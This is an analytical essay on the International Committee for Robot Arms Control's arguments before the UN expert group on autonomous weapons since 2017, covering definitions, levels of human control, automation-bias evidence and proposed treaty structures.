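# ICRAC and the UN expert group on autonomous weapons since 2017

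## ICRAC, the weapons convention and the first expert meeting in 2017

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) is an association of academics and other experts who want international limits on robot weapons. Its main concern is autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann, the philosopher Peter Asaro and the bioethicist Robert Sparrow founded it in Sheffield in September 2009. Its *Mission Statement* (2009) called for governments to start discussing arms control for military robots, including a ban on armed autonomous machines. Governments did start, and since 2017 ICRAC has put its case to a UN group of government experts in Geneva. There is still no treaty. The conference that could have opened negotiations ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to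 do so.

ICRAC lists just under forty members. Most work at universities, in fields including computer science, law, philosophy and international relations, and a few work for other campaign groups such as Article 36 and PAX. Sharkey chaired ICRAC in 2017, and Asaro chairs it now. ICRAC co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (now Stop Killer Robots), the coalition of non-governmental organisations that lobbies for a treaty. It still writes its own papers, and its emphasis sometimes differs from the campaign's. ICRAC is easily confused with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a separate and far larger body that also takes part in the talks.

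### How the convention works

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, or "High Contracting Parties". The main treaty contains only general provisions, and the bans and restrictions are in five protocols. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, these cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Any party may propose another protocol. The parties meet every year, and about every five years they hold a Review Conference, which can set a mandate to negotiate a new protocol. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons often cite the 1995 laser protocol because states agreed to it before anyone had used the weapon.

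A decision passes only if no party objects. According to Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, this practice arose almost by accident. In 1980 the delegates adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. Under the rules of procedure, later decisions follow Article 8 of the convention, which requires the parties to adopt new protocols in the same manner as the convention itself. The UN's legal office advised in 1995 that the parties were not bound by this history and could choose another procedure. That advice makes little difference to the expert group, because the parties wrote consensus into its mandate. Rosert describes the effect as a de facto veto for every member. The treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions exist because their supporters gave up on the CCW and negotiated elsewhere.

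ICRAC attends as an observer. Under the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), non-governmental organisations may attend public meetings and submit written contributions at their own cost. They may also speak in plenary if the presiding officer invites them and the meeting approves. The 2011 conference used the same rules, according to Disarmament Insight (2011). Only states take part in decisions, so ICRAC cannot vote on or block them. Only states can file official working papers, as the campaign's coordinator notes (Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*). ICRAC's own "working papers" are handouts that its members present at side events, which are briefings campaigners hold alongside the official sessions. Observers' access depends on the states present. Russia held up the 2024 annual meeting to press for limits on observers' participation,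 as Varella (2024) describes in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*.

### The Group and its mandates

States first discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW at informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and ICRAC spoke there too. In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference replaced these with a formal Group of Governmental Experts (the Group), open to all parties. Its mandates since then:

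- **December 2016:** ten days of meetings in 2017, with Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India in the chair.
- **November 2017:** ten more days in 2018 on the same terms.
- **2018 to 2021:** renewals. In 2018 and 2019 the Group adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles.
- **2022 and 2023:** work on options for a "normative and operational framework", with the existing protocols as one model, in the wording that the United Nations (2022) published.
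- **2023 decision, for 2024 to 2026:** ten days a year to draft elements of a possible instrument, with a report due at the Seventh Review Conference.

The Group adopted its last report under that mandate by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks to delegates in a United Nations (2026) transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the text "significantly watered down".

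### One week in November 2017

The parties had planned two sessions for 2017. According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017), the first would take place in April if the funding was in order by 1 March, and otherwise in August. Brazil, which owed most of the money due to the convention, had paid nothing since 2010, and Wareham writes that the CCW's president cancelled the meeting after several warnings. Davis and Verbruggen, in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, also attribute the cancellation to a UN accounting system that requires parties to pay the whole cost of a meeting before it starts. Brazil paid its debt later in the year, and the Group met from 13 to 17 November, with 86 countries present. Brazil and Iraq backed a ban on the first day and Uganda did so on the last, which brought the number of states in favour to 22.

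ICRAC had prepared a handout in question-and-answer form, and its member Denise Garcia presented it at a side event that Monday. Much of ICRAC's *Memorandum for delegates at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) concerns international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. The law requires a commander to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, using whatever information is available. A weapon with many sensors produces more information than an old-fashioned bomb, and ICRAC argued that the commander must therefore use that information. On this view, better technology makes human control more feasible and so raises the standard of care. This is a good reply to the claim that precise autonomous weapons would satisfy the law by themselves, but it assumes that a human has time to look at the data.

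ICRAC also answered the suggestion that machines would fight more humanely because they feel no anger or fear. It replied that they would feel no compassion either, that they would relieve soldiers of the moral burden of killing, and that letting a machine decide to kill denies the victim's dignity. ICRAC also argued that autonomous weapons could threaten stability. Two hostile drone swarms close to each other would have to react within a split second. If one side's software mistook a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, the swarms could exchange fire before anyone had time to intervene, and nobody could have tested the two programs against each other beforehand.

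The memorandum's account of AI is now outdated. ICRAC told delegates that the techniques had "not improved much since the 1980s" and that progress came from more data and cheaper processing. It also expected machines to remain unable to tell combatants from civilians for the foreseeable future. Arguments that rest on the limits of software need checking again in 2026. The arguments about dignity and runaway escalation do not depend on those limits, and faster software increases the risk of escalation.

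### Sharkey's statement

Sharkey addressed the Group on 15 November, in a statement that ICRAC (2017) published. He first addressed the fear that a ban would hold back useful technology. He said ICRAC wanted to prohibit autonomy in only two functions, selecting a target and applying violent force to it, which delegates call the critical functions. Such a ban, he said, would have "absolutely no impact" on civilian or other military uses of autonomy.

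The civilian half of that claim was already largely agreed. Davis and Verbruggen report that the experts on the Group's technology panel, who disagreed about a good deal else, all thought a ban unlikely to interfere with peaceful AI. ICRAC's memorandum pointed to the laser protocol, under which states banned lasers that blind soldiers without banning the lasers in CD players. The military half is harder to accept as stated. Software that recognises targets and recommends them to a human gunner already does most of what a weapon would have to do to operate without one. A ban on the function leaves such software legal, as ICRAC promised, but a legal system could then be made into an illegal one with little change. Two of the invited experts thought that inspectors could verify a ban with industry's help, much as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

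Sharkey then addressed delegates who believed that nobody was building these weapons yet. He said companies had announced autonomous fighter jets, tanks, submarines, ships and drone swarms, though none was in service. He named only one company, the Russian arms maker Kalashnikov, which had announced a "fully automated combat module" that would use neural networks to identify targets and make decisions. He added that ICRAC could not verify such claims, so the example is evidence of little more than what a manufacturer wanted to sell. His broader warning that the underlying technology existed and could soon be deployed looks better supported, since by September 2026 Human Rights Watch was citing growing reports of autonomous weapons in use on the battlefield.

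Sharkey thought a one-line definition would be enough, and proposed weapons which "once launched can select targets and apply violent force without meaningful human control". States could then discuss the question he cared about, which was what kinds of human control they find acceptable. He said that researchers had studied how people supervise computers for thirty years, but that he had never heard anyone mention that work in the room. He also complained about token efforts to place a human somewhere "in" or "on" the control loop while the machine did more and more.

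Sharkey's one-line definition includes "meaningful human control", a term whose meaning states dispute (ICRAC gave its own account the following year). Two governments could therefore both accept the definition and still disagree about whether it covers a particular missile.

He closed by asking for at least four weeks of talks in 2018 on human control and the start of a process towards a legally binding instrument. ICRAC got neither. The campaign had also asked for four weeks, but few states argued for more than two, mostly because of the cost, as Wareham explains. The states disagreed widely about a binding instrument. The Non-Aligned Movement, with more than a hundred members, wanted new law. France and Germany proposed a political declaration and a code of conduct, neither legally binding. Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed discussing even politically binding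 measures.

The report the Group adopted on the Friday evening was modest. Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting* says states agreed that IHL applies fully to all weapons, including autonomous ones, that states remain responsible for the weapons they deploy, and that the Group's work should not hamper civilian research. They chose three subjects for 2018: the characteristics of the weapons, the interaction of humans and machines, and options for dealing with the problem. Most delegations found the draft unambitious, and Gill told them that, speaking for his own country, he shared their disappointment. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons concludes its work for 2017* (2017) blamed the consensus rule, which let a minority block a majority that was ready to act.

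### The dispute over definitions

ICRAC wanted to define the weapon by what it does. In the memorandum, it described AI as an umbrella term for techniques that automate tasks people normally think require intelligence, which makes the term useless as a legal boundary. It gave the example of a swarm of hobby drones fitted with heat sensors and small explosive charges and programmed to attack anything at body temperature. The drones would select and attack people with no human involved, but a definition based on how advanced the software is would miss them because they need hardly any AI.

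ICRAC argued the point again when the Group met in April 2018. On 9 April Thompson Chengeta, a lawyer, urged states to concentrate on the requirement of human control "rather than technical definitions of autonomy" (ICRAC, 2018). He said that control over the critical functions and a ban on fully autonomous weapons were inseparable. States should ask how much control the law requires at each step, from development to use, and should reject any notion of control that leaves nobody accountable. On 10 April Sharkey warned delegates against chasing definitions "down the rabbit hole of AI" (ICRAC, 2018). It was enough, Sharkey said, that a machine makes the decisions about target selection and force, whatever the computing method.

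This definition was better than the one he had offered in November. He took it from the ICRC's, and it no longer included "meaningful human control". The new wording describes a kind of weapon without specifying how much control the law should demand, so states could agree on the definition without having settled that question.

Many governments nevertheless wanted to work on definitions first, and the Group's mandate supported them. The 2016 Review Conference had put the characteristics of the weapons and a working definition at the top of the Group's agenda. Belgium submitted a paper on a definition and the United States one on characteristics, both listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2017). Even the campaign differed from ICRAC, recommending that states spend 2018 on "characteristics or elements of a working definition".

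The states had difficulty settling which weapons the talks should cover. Davis and Verbruggen summarise the open questions from Gill's account of the debate: whether to include systems already in service, whether to cover defensive as well as offensive systems, and whether to separate fully autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones. A government that already owns an automated defence against incoming missiles has good reason to want these questions answered before it agrees to negotiate. Some states held that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet, and Israel cited their "futuristic nature" as a reason to go slowly. Brazil, Ireland and Switzerland objected to confining the talks to future technology. Others thought it was too early for any working definition.

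Read literally, Sharkey's functional definition covers a gun that shoots down missiles by itself as well as a drone that hunts people, so it does not settle how a treaty should treat defensive systems. ICRAC's four founders had seen this problem years before. They all endorsed the Berlin Statement of October 2010, which ICRAC publishes beside its mission statement. Its signatories accepted that a treaty would need rigorous and specific definitions, and that it might make exceptions for long-customary automation or for protecting life against immediate threats. The disagreement in 2017 was therefore about when to define the weapons. The governments wanted to know what a treaty would cover before they negotiated, while ICRAC expected the search for an exact definition to use up the time.

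Experience supported ICRAC on that point. Earlier talks had stalled over definitions, so Gill steered the 2017 session away from them. Others also described the weapon by its function, as ICRAC did. Norway told the Group in 2017 that it thought of the weapon as one that searches for, identifies and engages targets without human intervention, and the functional description in the chair's draft of March 2026 did not mention AI.

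## ICRAC's two working papers on human control

Defining an autonomous weapon by its function leaves open how much a person must do for a weapon to count as under human control. ICRAC members gave different answers in two working papers. According to ICRAC's *Research* page, Noel Sharkey wrote working paper 3 for the Group's April 2018 meeting, and Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini wrote working paper 4 for the August 2019 meeting. Sharkey described five levels of control and rejected three outright. Amoroso and Tamburrini kept the levels but allowed exceptions, including one for the automatic missile defences that armed forces already use.

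### Sharkey's five levels

Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, starts from psychology. People use fast, automatic reasoning to ride a bicycle or play tennis, and slow, deliberate reasoning to make a diplomatic decision. Fast reasoning comes first. People can override it, but only if they have attention to spare, and stress or a demand for a quick answer easily disrupts deliberation. Sharkey lists four weaknesses that make fast reasoning dangerous for choosing targets:

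- People overlook ambiguity. If something looks like a legitimate target, they feel certain that it is one.
- They invent causes and intentions. Someone watching men load muckrakes onto a truck may see them loading rifles.
- They prefer to believe. They tend to accept a computer's suggestion without looking for evidence against it (automation bias) and to notice whatever confirms what they already thought.
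- They ignore missing evidence. A man firing a rifle looks hostile until somebody checks the surroundings and sees the wolf that is after his goats.

He then adapts a scale from engineering research on how people supervise machines.

| Level | Who does what | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target, then starts the attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really can deliberate |
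| 3 | Software picks a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software picks a target and attacks unless a person vetoes it in a limited time | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Software picks a target and attacks with nobody involved | Unacceptable |

Most of the controversy is about the line between levels 2 and 3, since a person has the last word in both. Sharkey warns that operators may simply take the top entry on a ranked list, and a list with one clear favourite works much like a request for approval. He also has a legal objection to level 4, where the attack goes ahead unless somebody intervenes. He thinks this undermines the presumptions in the law of war that protect civilians.

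He ends with five conditions for meaningful human control. A commander or operator should:

1. understand the whole situation in the target area when starting a specific attack;
2. be able to notice and react to anything that has changed since the planning, such as a target that is no longer legitimate;
3. take an active mental part in the attack;
4. have enough time to think about the target, the need for the attack and the harm it might do by the way or by accident;
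5. have a quick way to suspend or abort the attack.

These conditions are demanding. An artillery crew firing at a distant map reference rarely has full awareness of what is there, so many ordinary weapons would fail the first condition if it were read literally. Sharkey also gives no figure for how much time is enough.

### The evidence on automation bias

Sharkey's main experimental evidence against level 3 is a study of an interface for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. He writes that operators became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong. He cites *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006), which discusses automation bias at length but does not report the experiment. The experiment appears in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain.

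The experiment tested 64 engineering students at the University of Virginia after about an hour and a half of training. Each student received a printed table of missiles and targets and had to choose which missile to divert to a newly discovered target. They did this twice, once with the table alone and once with added symbols showing the computer's ratings of three candidate missiles. For half of the students, the missile the computer rated highest was the wrong choice, because they had intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account.

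The students decided faster with the ratings (p < 0.001), but their overall accuracy did not change significantly (p = 0.222). When they had ratings, they made more mistakes if the recommendation was wrong than if it was right (p = 0.024). Cummings and Guerlain concluded that the ratings could cause automation bias and left them out of their next prototype, though they cautioned that the test did not prove this.

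This is weaker support than Sharkey's summary implies. The students chose a missile, not a target, and they chose it from a ranked list, which is closer to his level 2 than to level 3. Those given a bad recommendation also had extra intelligence to weigh, which may have made their problem harder. Other studies support the general point better. Cummings and Guerlain describe one in which pilots dealing with ice in flight did better than unaided pilots when a computer's advice was accurate, and worse when it was wrong. In another, which Cummings cites, 39 of 40 people followed incorrect automated instructions even though they could have checked them.

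Sharkey's example of level 4 is the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to Cummings, the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer. Sharkey places the losses in "the 2004 Iraq war", probably because Cummings gives the same year, but they happened in 2003, the Tornado's in late March and the F/A-18's in April (The Washington Post, 2004).

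The wrong date matters less than the cause, which was more complicated than a short time to veto. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, that the batteries were weakly connected to the rest of the air defences, and that Patriot ran largely automatically, with operators the army had trained to trust the software. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an assessment for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) reports that two of only eleven American Patriot engagements were against friendly aircraft. He blames automation bias, which he traces to design, training and a culture of "trusting the system without question". The board still recommended more operator control, and Hawley's team recommended that soldiers make the final decision to fire, both of which ICRAC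 would have wanted.

The experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where they could check the advice against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimates are 8.3% and 18.2%. Training may explain the difference, but the experiment could not establish that.

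Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a bigger problem than trust. That figure is doubtful because the trial counts suggest that it includes cases where people's first answer already agreed with the AI and they had nothing to change.

The result for wrong advice is encouraging for armies and counts somewhat against Sharkey's argument, but does not refute it. The participants were not under fire, and they gave their own answer before they saw the computer's, whereas a level 3 operator starts from the computer's choice. A weapon that made operators decide before seeing the computer's choice might deserve a more favorable assessment than Sharkey gives level 3, though none of these studies compared the two arrangements. Better software will not remove the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which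 people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

### Control in use and control by design

Sharkey presented his conditions to the Group on 11 April 2018, in a statement that ICRAC (2018) published. He merged some of them, leaving three, and said that they should hold for every attack. He also divided human control into two parts. Control in use (he called it "control by use") is what the operator must do when choosing and attacking a target, and the rules on targeting govern it. Control by design means building a weapon that cannot operate without meaningful human control. He argued that a weapon whose design makes sufficient control impossible is illegal however carefully soldiers use it.

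Under this division, it is not enough for a government to promise that its soldiers will always supervise a weapon that works perfectly well without them, because control by design would forbid it to build such a weapon. In August 2018 Elke Schwarz repeated the point for ICRAC and also responded to governments that rely on checking weapons before they enter service. She said that a weapons review or a good design is not itself a form of human control, and that states cannot delegate decisions about life and death to a review process any more than to a machine (ICRAC, 2018).

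In a March 2019 statement (ICRAC, 2019), Peter Asaro credited the distinction to the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a research group, and offered the three conditions as a starting point for negotiating a treaty. He wanted principles general enough to cover every weapon. He said a detailed account of how people control each type in each context would be "far too complex". Five months later, two of his ICRAC colleagues proposed exceptions for specific types and models of weapon.

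### Exceptions for particular weapons

In *What Makes Human Control Over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini begin by deriving three purposes of human control from three familiar objections to autonomous weapons. Machines may fail to tell civilians from soldiers, so a person must act as a fail-safe who can stop a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. Machines may also do something that would be a war crime if a human did it, and the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer may all plead that they neither intended nor foresaw it, so control must ensure that someone is legally accountable. Finally, human dignity requires that a moral agent make any decision affecting people's lives, bodies or property, including those of enemy soldiers.

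Amoroso and Tamburrini then argue that no single formula can serve these purposes for every weapon. The Dutch government held that commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. That may be enough for a bunker whose position they know, but it is too lax for a weapon that searches for targets after launch, because civilians may have arrived since the attack was planned. A uniform duty of close control is too strict, because it could ban the American Phalanx, the Israeli Iron Dome and the German MANTIS, which shoot down incoming shells and missiles and whose legality no one had disputed. Sharkey's verdicts fit this description of excessive strictness, though Amoroso and Tamburrini do not name him as an example.

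Their solution is to make levels 1 and 2 the default for all weapons and let states agree on exceptions, in the form of "if-then" rules. The "if" covers the weapon's mission, the place where it operates and the way it behaves. The "then" is the level of control that the law would require. They suggest the following:

- Level 3, with a person approving each attack, may be enough for targets that people identified and located in advance. It may also be enough in places without civilians, such as a desert or the high seas, where somebody must still check for enemies who are out of the fight.
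- Level 4, with a person able to veto, may be enough for weapons with exclusively defensive functions.
- Loitering, swarming and learned behaviour make a weapon less predictable and are strong reasons to insist on levels 1 and 2.
- Level 5 is never enough.

Amoroso and Tamburrini test the last rule on missiles that guide themselves after launch. If an operator fires a salvo at a particular line of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, a person has still chosen the targets, so this counts as level 1. But when the British Brimstone missile searches for targets inside a box the operator has drawn, the missile selects the targets. They call this a borderline case but would not exempt it. They point out that in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version with human target selection because the autonomous one did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan.

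They also want operators to receive understandable information and an explanation of why the software recommends a target. They accept that most deep neural networks could not provide this in 2019, so the requirement would exclude much modern AI even where a human gives final approval.

### Three weapons compared

Some warships carry guns like the Phalanx, which fire at incoming missiles unless a sailor stops them. Sharkey classes this as level 4 and considers it unacceptable, even for defence. The sailor has only a few seconds to decide, which is the kind of pressure he warns about. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow such a gun because it only defends the ship. Their answer is more practical, as governments are unlikely to give up a defence that their sailors depend on. However, they concede in a footnote that some attacks call for a response faster than any human can follow, and they suggest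 special rules for such cases. The sailor could not use the veto in time, so the weapon would in effect operate at level 5.

The Patriot shootdowns are also a problem for this exception. Patriot was being used for missile defence in 2003 when, according to Hawley, it misclassified the Tornado as a radar-seeking missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic one. Amoroso and Tamburrini could fix this within their own scheme by making the exception depend on place too, for instance by requiring closer control wherever friendly or civilian aircraft are flying.

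If a commander studies a radar site that planners have already mapped, orders a strike on it and can call the strike off, this would be level 1 in both papers. If software instead proposes the strike when the aircraft arrives and an operator only has to approve it, that is level 3, which Sharkey rejects because the operator will tend to say yes. Amoroso and Tamburrini may accept level 3 here, since people chose the target during planning and the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. But a hurried operator is likely to miss a change, so this exception depends on giving the operator a current view of the site and time to look at it.

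The papers agree about a loitering munition that circles near a town looking for military vehicles. Operating on its own, it is at level 5, which both papers rule out. If it sends an operator one vehicle at a time for approval, Sharkey objects as before, and Amoroso and Tamburrini also object in this case because the munition loiters, nobody knew its targets in advance, and civilians are nearby. Both papers require a person to find the vehicle or choose it from several candidates, with enough time to notice, for example, that the men beside a truck are loading farm tools.

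### The American objection

The best case against ICRAC's approach is in the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the Group's August meeting. The United States argued that the aim is to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, and that control is only one means of doing so. An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve the computer's strikes has control of the weapon but exercises hardly any judgement. Automation can improve judgement by taking over basic tasks and leaving the operator time to think about the wider situation. Sometimes it helps to take control away from the operator. The US Air Force has a system that takes control of an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns control once the danger is over, which is what the pilot would want.

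The United States also warned that technical progress would soon make any fixed standard obsolete, and preferred that each state review its own weapons. Schwarz told the same meeting not to mistake such reviews for human control.

The two sides agree on more than their vocabulary suggests. The button-presser in the American paper is the same as Sharkey's level 3 operator, and Amoroso and Tamburrini cite that paper when they reject a single level of control for all weapons. The two sides disagree about what happens between the order and the attack. A commander's intentions cover only what the commander foresaw. If a bus full of civilians parks beside the radar after launch, a missile can strike the radar exactly as ordered and kill people whom the commander meant to spare. Asaro answered in March 2019 that people must judge the validity of every attack at the time it takes place.

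American policy goes part of the way towards this. It treats a strike as unintended if the facts have changed significantly since a commander authorised it, for example because of a ceasefire. A weapon that cannot finish a strike in the time the commander intended must stop or get further instructions. But the rule does not require anybody to look at the target again within that time.

Patriot is a poor example for the American side. The United States listed it among the defensive systems for which less human involvement might be more appropriate, and concluded from the shootdowns that operators needed better training. The Defense Science Board had also asked for changes in training, but as part of giving operators more control. On accountability, the United States replied that people remain responsible for their decisions to use force, whatever weapon they choose. This principle is true,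 but it does not help a prosecutor who must prove that a commander intended, knew of or recklessly risked an attack that nobody could have predicted.

ICRAC's papers are weakest on whether human control saves lives. The experiments show that people follow bad advice from a computer, but they don't show that people choose better without one, and in the Tomahawk study the ratings made no significant difference to overall accuracy. People in full control also make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew overruled it, while Cummings blames a display that made it hard to see that the aircraft was climbing. If automatic weapons made fewer such errors than people do, the fail-safe argument would be much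 weaker, and ICRAC would have to rely on accountability and moral agency. It would then need to say how many additional civilian deaths a human decision is worth, which neither paper discusses.

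## The treaty ICRAC backs: prohibitions and positive obligations

A treaty could ban autonomous weapons, as the 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers. Or it could require states to keep weapons under human control, which is called a positive obligation. The two overlap, because a state that must keep every weapon under human control may not use one that nobody controls. But a ban requires defining autonomous weapons, while the obligation covers all weapons and requires defining human control. ICRAC began by backing a ban, but by April 2018 Chengeta was telling the Group that the ban was inseparable from the requirement of human control.

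### A treaty built on a duty

In their 2019 working paper, Amoroso and Tamburrini outlined a treaty built on the duty. They doubted that the CCW would take it up soon, since the United States and other major military powers opposed a binding instrument. They listed six minimum contents:

1. A preamble setting out the legal and ethical concerns, to guide the interpretation of everything after it.
2. A general rule that all weapon systems must remain under meaningful human control.
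3. Duties to train commanders and operators in the limits of autonomous targeting and the risk of automation bias.
4. Duties to design weapons that give operators understandable information and explain their recommendations.
5. Rules on use, with close human control as the default and agreed exceptions for particular weapons.
6. Measures for transparency, verification and building confidence.

Under the last heading, states might have to tell each other which weapons they wanted to exempt and why. Amoroso and Tamburrini also took up an older proposal, made by Gubrud and Altmann in ICRAC's second working paper, that states keep records of each engagement. A treaty organisation could demand the records if it had enough evidence of illegal autonomous operation.

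The outline doesn't list banned weapons, but a weapon that attacks without human involvement would be illegal because no state could use it and still fulfil the duty. Amoroso and Tamburrini also expected the duty to slow war to the speed of human reactions. That would reduce the risk of the accidental battle between drone swarms that ICRAC had described in 2017, but by less if the swarms counted as defensive weapons, for which the paper allows looser control.

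In a 2020 article written in their own names and not for ICRAC, Elvira Rosert and the ICRAC member Frank Sauer gave strategic reasons for preferring a duty of human control to a ban. They compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with the successful ones against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. People know what a mine is, and campaigners could show photographs of people who had lost limbs. Everyone can imagine going blind. But autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and its degree can vary from one task to the next. An autonomous drone may look like a remote-controlled one, and it leaves no characteristic wound. Rosert and Sauer concluded that campaigners should stop treating autonomous weapons as a category to ban and instead ask states to write human control into IHL.

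Rosert and Sauer also advised campaigners to rest the case on human dignity. The campaign had relied heavily on the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants, an argument that had worked against mines. They warned that better technology might make that argument obsolete. The objection that a machine should not decide who dies does not weaken as software improves. This was good advice, and it also applied to ICRAC's own 2017 memorandum.

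The positive obligation has its own weakness, because governments can easily support human control in general. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate called human control important for compliance with IHL but wanted each state to decide on its forms and methods, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. If each state defines the duty for itself, the duty forbids very little, so there is still reason to prohibit some things outright.

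### Two tiers

The two-tier approach prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The ICRC set out a version in May 2021. It recommended prohibiting weapons whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, and weapons that target people. For the others it recommended several limits:

- on the targets, for example only objects that are military by nature;
- on the duration, area and scale of an operation;
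- on the situations of use, for example only places without civilians.

It also wanted a person to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off. An object is military by nature if it exists for war, such as a tank, a warship or a military radar. A bus or a bridge becomes a lawful target only because of its location, purpose or use.

Asaro adopted this outline for ICRAC on 13 May 2025, in a published statement on ethics. He gave it in New York, at consultations held under a UN General Assembly resolution, rather than in the Group. He said ethics had not been the Group's main subject of discussion for many years. In his version, a machine may select targets among objects that are military by nature, if people can safely supervise it. It may not select people or civilian objects, even when the enemy is using those objects for military purposes and soldiers could lawfully attack them.

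This is more permissive than either of ICRAC's working papers. A drone that hunts tanks while an operator watches chooses its own targets. Sharkey would have banned it, and Amoroso and Tamburrini accepted that degree of autonomy only in defensive weapons.

Asaro excluded civilian objects because he considered proportionality a moral judgement. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Somebody therefore has to weigh a target's value to an operation against a power station's value to a community and the lives of the people nearby. Asaro argued that these values are not numbers, so programmers who assign numbers to them do so arbitrarily, and those who let software learn the numbers from data have given up responsibility for choosing them. He concluded that any life taken on an algorithm's decision is taken arbitrarily, however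 accurate the weapon.

If this argument works, it rules out more than Asaro wants. A tank is military by nature, but an attack on a tank parked outside a school raises the same question of proportionality as an attack on a power station. If no machine may answer that question, no machine may select the tank either, unless a person has made sure that no civilians are near it. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives a better reason for treating the two kinds of object differently. A tank is still a military object when the weapon arrives, whereas a bus that carried soldiers earlier may be carrying civilians again. That reason concerns mistaken identity, not proportionality, so a treaty on these lines would also need the ICRC's limits on place and time.

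Asaro argues that whoever weighs lives must understand what a life is worth. His argument also does not show that people weigh lives consistently, and he could hold to it even if software gave more consistent answers.

### Killing people who are lawful targets

To attack people, a machine needs a target profile, a digital description of what to look for. In Asaro's view, those who design such a weapon authorise killings before there is any particular person to consider. An attacker who destroys a tank aims to remove a threat and accepts that the crew may die, but a machine that searches for people is designed to destroy them. Asaro feared that accepting this on the battlefield would make it more acceptable elsewhere.

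But the law of war already allows soldiers to kill enemy soldiers, even sleeping ones, and Asaro conceded that infantry on foot could arguably count as military objects by nature. An artillery officer who shells a trench authorises the deaths of people the officer will never see. If killing soldiers in these ways is compatible with their dignity, ICRAC needs to explain why killing them with a machine is not.

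Asaro could answer that the officer has judged one trench at one moment, while a profile covers a type of person every time someone uses the weapon. This is a real difference, but one of degree. A commander who releases a weapon for ten minutes over a trench that scouts have been watching has made almost as specific a judgement as the artillery officer. The comparison with tanks does not help much either, because a commander who uses a tank profile also authorises the deaths of the crew in advance, though a weapon that recognises only tanks will not attack a crew that has climbed out and run.

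The ICRC replies more directly that wounded or surrendering soldiers are not lawful targets, and that it is hard to envisage realistic combat in which a weapon that attacks people would not pose a significant risk of violating IHL. It adds that police forces might acquire such weapons, although human rights law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The argument about surrender depends on machines being bad at recognising it, so the technical progress that worried Rosert and Sauer could undermine this argument too. The dignity argument avoids that problem but will persuade only people who already see a moral difference between the profile and the artillery barrage, so ICRAC has good reason to keep using both arguments.

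### Testing and victims

Asaro gave a technical statement at the same consultations. In it, ICRAC warned that the technology behind autonomous weapons is "dangerously unsuitable" for the complex and changing conditions of conflict, and that testing is difficult and slow. It expected the weapons to increase civilian harm and was concerned that private technology companies were speeding up the weapons' production and promotion.

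Matthew Bolton, an ICRAC member who co-directs the International Disarmament Institute at Pace University, made the third statement that day, which ICRAC also published. He pointed out that weapons treaties had for almost three decades included duties to assist affected communities and clean up the environment, and that the discussion of autonomous weapons had neglected both. He asked who would deal with the pollution if an autonomous weapon sank a ship, and who would secure medical care for civilians disabled by an armed drone and prosecute those responsible. Bolton urged states to consider such duties before any negotiations began, but did not insist on including them. He also warned against copying provisions from other treaties, since new provisions should fill gaps in the law and not weaken existing obligations.

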